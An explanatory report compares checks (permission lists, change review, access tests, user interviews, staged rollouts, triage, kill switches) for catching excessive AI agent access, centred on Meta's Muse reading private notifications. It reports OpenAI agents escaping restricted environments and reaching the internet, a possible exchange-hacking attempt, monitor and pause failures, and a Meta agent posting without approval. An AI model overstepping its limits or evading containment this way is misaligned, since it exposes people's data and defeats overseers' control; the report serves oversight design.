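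The rate of one in 1,000 is invented, but the real rate for a silent permission may be no higher. To report this one, a tester had to own an Android phone, receive private messages in an app they had not connected to Muse, get a reminder that revealed the access, and find it odd enough to post about it. If only a third of the 3,000 testers had Android phones, the chance of at least one report would fall to 63%. If all of them had Android phones, but the product team took only one report in five seriously, the chance that any report led to action would be 45%.

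Even a reviewer with only a 50% chance of questioning the entry when reading a list of permissions would be as likely to catch the mistake as about 700 testers combined, and the review would happen before Muse had read anyone's messages.

### Listing every permission

An engineer on the product team would draft the list of permissions, and someone from the privacy or security staff would question it. Android apps have to declare the permissions they may request in a file called the manifest, so software can extract the names in seconds. Writing down what each permission gives access to, what it is for and who is responsible for it takes longer. For a product like Muse, this might take two people a week, and a reviewer could then read each entry in a few minutes.

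The wording matters a good deal, as these two invented entries for the same permission show:

| | Vague entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Notifications | Android notification access |
| What it reaches | Alerts on the phone | The text of incoming notifications from all apps, including decrypted private messages |
| Purpose | Make Muse more helpful | Remind users to answer messages |
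| Who sees the request | Users | Everyone, during set-up |
| Narrower option | Blank | Ask only people who turn on reminders |
| Owner | The Muse team | A named product manager |

A reviewer could easily approve the first entry. The second raises the question of why people who never asked for reminders should share their messages.

Even the second entry may understate the access. Melby, in *[device_state] add support for Apps > Special app access*, a note on a change to Android's code, gives the setting's name as "Notification read, reply & control". So Muse may have been able to reply to messages through notifications as well as read them, though nobody has reported that it sent replies. The note also mentions four filters, one of them for conversations, so Meta could perhaps have asked for notifications without the private messages, though that would have removed some reminders that people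 like.

The entry should also record how the agent gets the permission. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Notification access and notification listener policy*, device makers can designate an app as a "default notification listener", which receives all incoming notifications until the user turns this off. People download Muse, so it probably had to ask users for the permission during set-up.

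Even a complete list can mislead a reviewer who considers each item separately. On the Mac, accessibility tools and screenshots might each look reasonable for an assistant that operates a computer, but Muse read Signal by combining them. The list also leaves out access that nobody planned, such as the stray token that let a coding agent delete PocketOS's database.

### Reviewing every change

A list of approved permissions goes out of date as soon as a developer adds a new one. To prevent this, software can compare the permissions in each new version of the app with the list and stop the build if any are unapproved. Most versions would pass in seconds, while the few that need a new kind of access would wait for a reviewer, perhaps for a day.

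For Muse, this check would have recorded who added notification access, when and why. It would also have brought the access to a reviewer's attention while the feature was still easy to change.

The weakness is that access can become riskier while the list stays the same. Muse's built-in prompts to contact people between sessions make notification access more intrusive, because the agent can bring up a private message unasked. The same happens when the company turns a permission on for everyone instead of a few people, or opens the product to a new group of users. A sensible rule would send all of these changes to the reviewer, though this would lengthen the queue. Reviewers can also start approving by reflex, as users do, particularly if almost everything they see is harmless.

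### Testing what the agent can read

The first two checks rely on people's beliefs about the software, which may be wrong. OpenAI's written safety case for one model wrongly assumed that the model could not access the live internet, which it reached on 20 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the case made this assumption and also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

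For Muse, a test engineer could set up a new Android phone as an ordinary customer would and accept every request. They would install popular messaging and email apps, send each one a message with a different nonsense phrase, such as "copper walrus 4471", and ask Muse for the phrases. A model can't guess a phrase like that, so if Muse produced it, the engineer would know that the agent had read the message.

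This test would very probably have exposed the problem, since Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute got Muse to read Signal messages in much the same way. It might take a day for each kind of device at first, and much less once automated. Engineers would have to repeat it on every operating system, because a test on an iPhone alone would have suggested that Muse had no access to Signal.

The phone's other settings can also mislead a tester. A tester who had hidden message text in Signal's notifications would wrongly conclude that Muse couldn't read it. Signal's *Notifications* explains that on a Mac, a notification for a disappearing message shows only "New Message", whatever notification setting the user has chosen. Muse could presumably still read that message on the screen.

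An agent's failure to answer doesn't prove that it lacked access either. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that, when handling alerts, OpenAI staff sometimes took an agent's failure to get the information it wanted as a sign that it had not reached the outside world, even though it had sent requests there. Muse might likewise hold a message without repeating it, so the engineer would need to check the software's records of what Muse had retrieved.

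OpenAI now runs a harder version of this test on its research systems, where teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. A consumer company could have one agent search a test phone for private data. This would catch routes to that data that no engineer had thought of, but only the ones the agent found.

### Asking users what they think they granted

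Meta could know exactly what Muse can read and still not know what its users understand about that access. To test their understanding, a researcher could watch 20 people set up the agent and then ask each of them factual questions, such as whether Muse can read a message that arrives in Signal.

Interviewing users works much better than waiting for complaints. If one user in five wrongly believes the agent can't read the message, 20 interviews have about a 99% chance of finding at least one such person (1 − 0.8²⁰). The interviews would take about a week, mostly spent finding participants who don't work in technology. The Meta employee who received the reminder didn't recall being asked for access to other apps, so 20 members of the public probably wouldn't all have understood.

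The questions have to be about facts, because participants in Yan's study felt highly in control even as they approved actions that went beyond their tasks. Anyone asked about Signal may guess from the question that the agent can read it, so the researcher should also ask about things the agent can't do. Participants will remember the set-up screens better in the first interview than they would a month later, so the test should probably include a second interview.

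Even if a product team learns of the confusion, it may only add a sentence to the consent screen, which many people will skip. Asking for the permission only when someone turns on reminders would be more likely to help.

### Staging the release

The first four checks take place before the public gets the product, whereas a staged rollout exposes some customers to the fault.

Early on 8 September, Android Authority's *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* (2026) reported that Muse was in a closed test and that Meta planned to add people slowly through a waitlist and invitation codes. By that evening, Meta had opened it to iPhone and Android users in the United States, according to Android Authority's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026). Starting in one country limited the release, but Muse had millions of downloads within two weeks, so any slow stage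 after the launch must have been short.

More time would have helped only if Meta had been measuring the right things. Product managers tend to look at crashes, complaints and how many people come back, and notification access would have done well on all three. Better measures would be how many apps' notifications the agent reads for each user, and how many people turn the permission off once they learn about it. Meta could also have launched without notification access and added it later for 1% of users. This would have delayed the feature by perhaps two weeks and shown the effect of the permission itself.

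In December 2024, a new OpenAI service for collecting performance data overloaded the system that manages the company's servers. Multiplayer.it's *OpenAI spiega il blackout di ChatGPT* explains that stored copies of network addresses kept things working for a while, so the rollout continued before engineers understood the damage. ChatGPT and other services were disrupted for about three hours, and OpenAI promised better phased rollouts afterwards. The fault became apparent within the day, but an excessive permission may produce no symptom for months.

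### Handling employees' reports

Two employees in Meta's feedback group came close to fully diagnosing the notification problem. One described the unwanted reminder, and the other replied with its cause. Yet Muse could still read Signal messages when outsiders tested it, which The Straits Times took as a sign that the problem was ongoing. It is unclear who on the Muse team read the two posts or what they decided.

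Triage means sorting reports by urgency and sending each to someone who has to deal with it. Under a simple rule for agents, any report that an agent had information it shouldn't have would go to privacy staff outside the product team within a day. They would then try to reproduce the problem with the nonsense phrases. At an hour or two per report, one person could easily have handled the roughly two dozen posts that Reuters reviewed, although Meta presumably received many more.

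Triage goes wrong when reviewers accept the first explanation and close the report. The Muse team had reason to think many strange messages were hallucinations, but someone who expects a hallucination may not check whether the next message is real. Reviewers should keep a report open until they have looked at what the agent retrieved.

Employees also have to be willing to report problems. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers safety concerns as well as workplace conduct, offers ways to report anonymously, and bans retaliation. These protections may not be enough if the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed are right that their former colleagues are afraid to speak up.

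### OpenAI's disclosure deadlines

OpenAI has gone further than most by setting deadlines for public disclosure. On 16 September 2026, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with reports on six incidents. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Technical staff make the initial decision, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. An employee whose request for disclosure is refused can appeal to senior leadership, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

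OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* support this. OpenAI found some of the six incidents on 25 May, 114 days before it published them, and another on 9 August, 38 days before publication.

The first real test of the deadlines came within the week, when an agent reached the internet on Sunday 20 September. OpenAI published a technical report the following Friday, within the six-day target. This is encouraging, but it is a single case at a time of intense public attention, and it doesn't show that OpenAI discloses every incident. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, noted that the research firm Transluce AI had found signs of another OpenAI agent trying to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend, and that OpenAI had not answered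 questions about it.

Complex cases, which generally involve outside organisations, have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Some delay is reasonable, for example to give another company time to repair a flaw before attackers hear of it. But the people affected outside OpenAI may wait the longest. Mediafax reported that, before the framework existed, OpenAI took from 11 August to 10 September to tell Australia's government that an agent had entered a medical services portal.

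The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is stricter about when the reporting deadline starts. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that, after becoming aware of an incident, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report some other serious harms. Those reports go to regulators and not necessarily to the public.

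These rules would probably not have helped with a fault like Muse's. OpenAI's framework covers misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or limits. An agent that reads notifications because its makers gave it access to them has not departed from its intended behaviour. A company that wants to catch access mistakes would need to let employees flag the permission itself.

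### Switching access off

Once a report looks serious, someone has to decide whether to leave the permission on while staff investigate. A good rule would let the engineer on call switch off notification reading for all users without a meeting, while the rest of Muse kept working. Building such a switch might take a week or two. With each false alarm, users would miss some reminders for a few hours or days, a small harm compared with continued access to private messages.

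OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind for research. Software monitors its models' activity and urgently alerts the safety, security and research teams to any likely breach of an important security boundary. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are supposed to pause the activity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff now need evidence to let the activity continue, whereas in June the on-call staff let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also setting clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

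OpenAI's replay of the July incident provides some evidence that the alerts work. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that in the replay, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first got out, though OpenAI had improved the monitors with that incident in mind.

The incident on 20 September was a fairer test, with mixed results. The monitors flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, which left them confused about whether it should have. Business Standard reports that someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI also found similar cases whose severity its monitors had underrated.

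Detection mostly worked, but the pause came about two hours late. OpenAI has since built a system, the Control Room, that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. The company put the control in the computers that run its models, so it doesn't depend on each experiment having a working off switch. This addresses the fault that caused the delay, but staff still have to decide to give the command, and regular drills would show how long that decision takes.

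Thirty minutes is probably too short for a consumer permission, because deciding whether users understood a screen takes longer than checking a security alert. A day might be reasonable. The company would also need to delete what the agent had already collected.

### Meta's March 2026 incident

An incident at Meta six months before Muse's launch shows that these checks involve more than permissions. Futurism, citing The Information and The Verge, reports that an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see large amounts of company and user data that they were not authorised to view.

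Meta rated this a SEV1, its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response". But posting the response was itself an action, and the engineer had not approved it. The spokesperson also said the employee knew the advice came from a bot and could have avoided the problem with "other checks". That is true, but the company should not rely on every employee to be careful if a single employee's mistake can expose so much data.

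The incident combined overreach by the agent, a false answer and a person's mistaken change to a system. The checks would have dealt with these very differently:

- The permission list would have shown that the agent could post on the forum. A reviewer might have asked why it needed to post when it could have left the engineer a draft. The list would not have shown that the answer was wrong.
- Change review would have been the most useful check, provided it covered changes that people make to data access as well as changes to an agent's permissions. A second engineer who had to approve the change would have had a good chance of stopping it.
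- A test of what the agent could read would not have helped, because other employees, not the agent, gained access to the data.
- Asking users what they had granted would have done little. The employee knew the advice came from a bot, and the error lay in trusting it.
- A staged change could have reduced the harm by opening a small part of the data first.
- Employee reports could have shortened the exposure, but only after it began.
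- An automatic rule to undo any change that suddenly gives many people access to user data could have cut two hours to a few minutes.

Amazon has also had to strengthen this check. Its leaders told staff in March that changes made with AI were disrupting its shopping site, and promised more oversight of how staff deploy them, according to Futurism. Requiring a second approval only for the few changes that give access to private data would add little work.

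### Google's review of apps that read Gmail

Google already runs checks of this kind on other companies. It classes permission to read someone's Gmail as restricted, and since 2019 developers have had to go through a review to get it. They have to explain why the app needs each permission, show how it uses the data, and request the narrowest permission that works. If the app sends the data through its own servers, an outside assessor must also test the app's security, normally every year.

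The explanation of purpose is the part most likely to catch an access mistake, because Google's reviewers gain nothing from an on-time launch and can refuse the permission. The outside assessment looks for security weaknesses, such as poor storage of passwords, so an app can pass it while collecting more mail than its users realise.

Google's review can be slow and expensive. When Google announced the assessments, it estimated that each would cost a developer between $15,000 and $75,000, though cheaper options have appeared since. IFTTT, a service that connects other online services, dropped most of its Gmail functions in 2019 instead of rebuilding them to meet the new rules. This shows that the requirement reduces the number of apps with access to people's mail, but not that the review catches mistakes in the apps that remain. Google has not published figures that would show whether it does.

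The review also does not cover every route to the same information. An agent with access to Android notifications can read the sender, the subject and often the first lines of a new email without requesting access to Gmail, so it would not trigger the review.

### The privacy reviews the FTC ordered

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered Facebook to review its products for privacy. A 2012 order required the company to run a privacy programme and have an outside firm assess it every two years.

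The assessors who reviewed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 concluded that the controls were working effectively. In that period, Facebook had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data about its users, as many as 87 million by the company's later estimate. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz, and Facebook had allowed the quiz to collect data about their friends too. This was an access mistake, and the friends, like the sister whose Signal message Muse read, had not agreed to it. The assessors had mainly checked whether Facebook followed its own procedures, and a company can grant an excessive permission while following its procedures.

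In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a much stricter order. The company now has to review the privacy risks of each new or modified product before introducing it, and document the risks and safeguards. An outside assessor examines the privacy programme, and the chief executive certifies that the company complies. As written, these requirements come close to a permission list with a review of every change.

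In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply, citing gaps that the outside assessor had found, and proposed to bar it from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that the programme was adequate. Meta rejected the accusations. The case may mean that the reviews were poor, but it also suggests that the newer assessments were better than the old ones, because this time the assessor found problems.

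The FTC meant the 2019 order to last 20 years, so Meta presumably reviewed Muse under it. That review should have produced a document describing what Muse collects and why. If the entry on notifications mentioned other apps' private messages, someone at Meta knew about the access and accepted it. Otherwise, the reviewers missed the access. Montana's attorney general could ask for the document.

### Which checks suit which failures

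The ratings in this table are the author's assessment, based on the cases above and not on a controlled test. "Likely" means a check done competently would usually reveal the failure.

| Check | Access mistake | Overreach | Security flaw | Invented message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of permissions | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
| Review of each change | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | No |
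| Test of what the agent can read | Likely | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Test of what users think they granted | Likely | No | No | No |
| Staged rollout | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| Triage of employee reports | Possible | Likely | Possible | Likely |
| Rule for switching access off | Limits harm only | Limits harm only | Limits harm only | Little effect |
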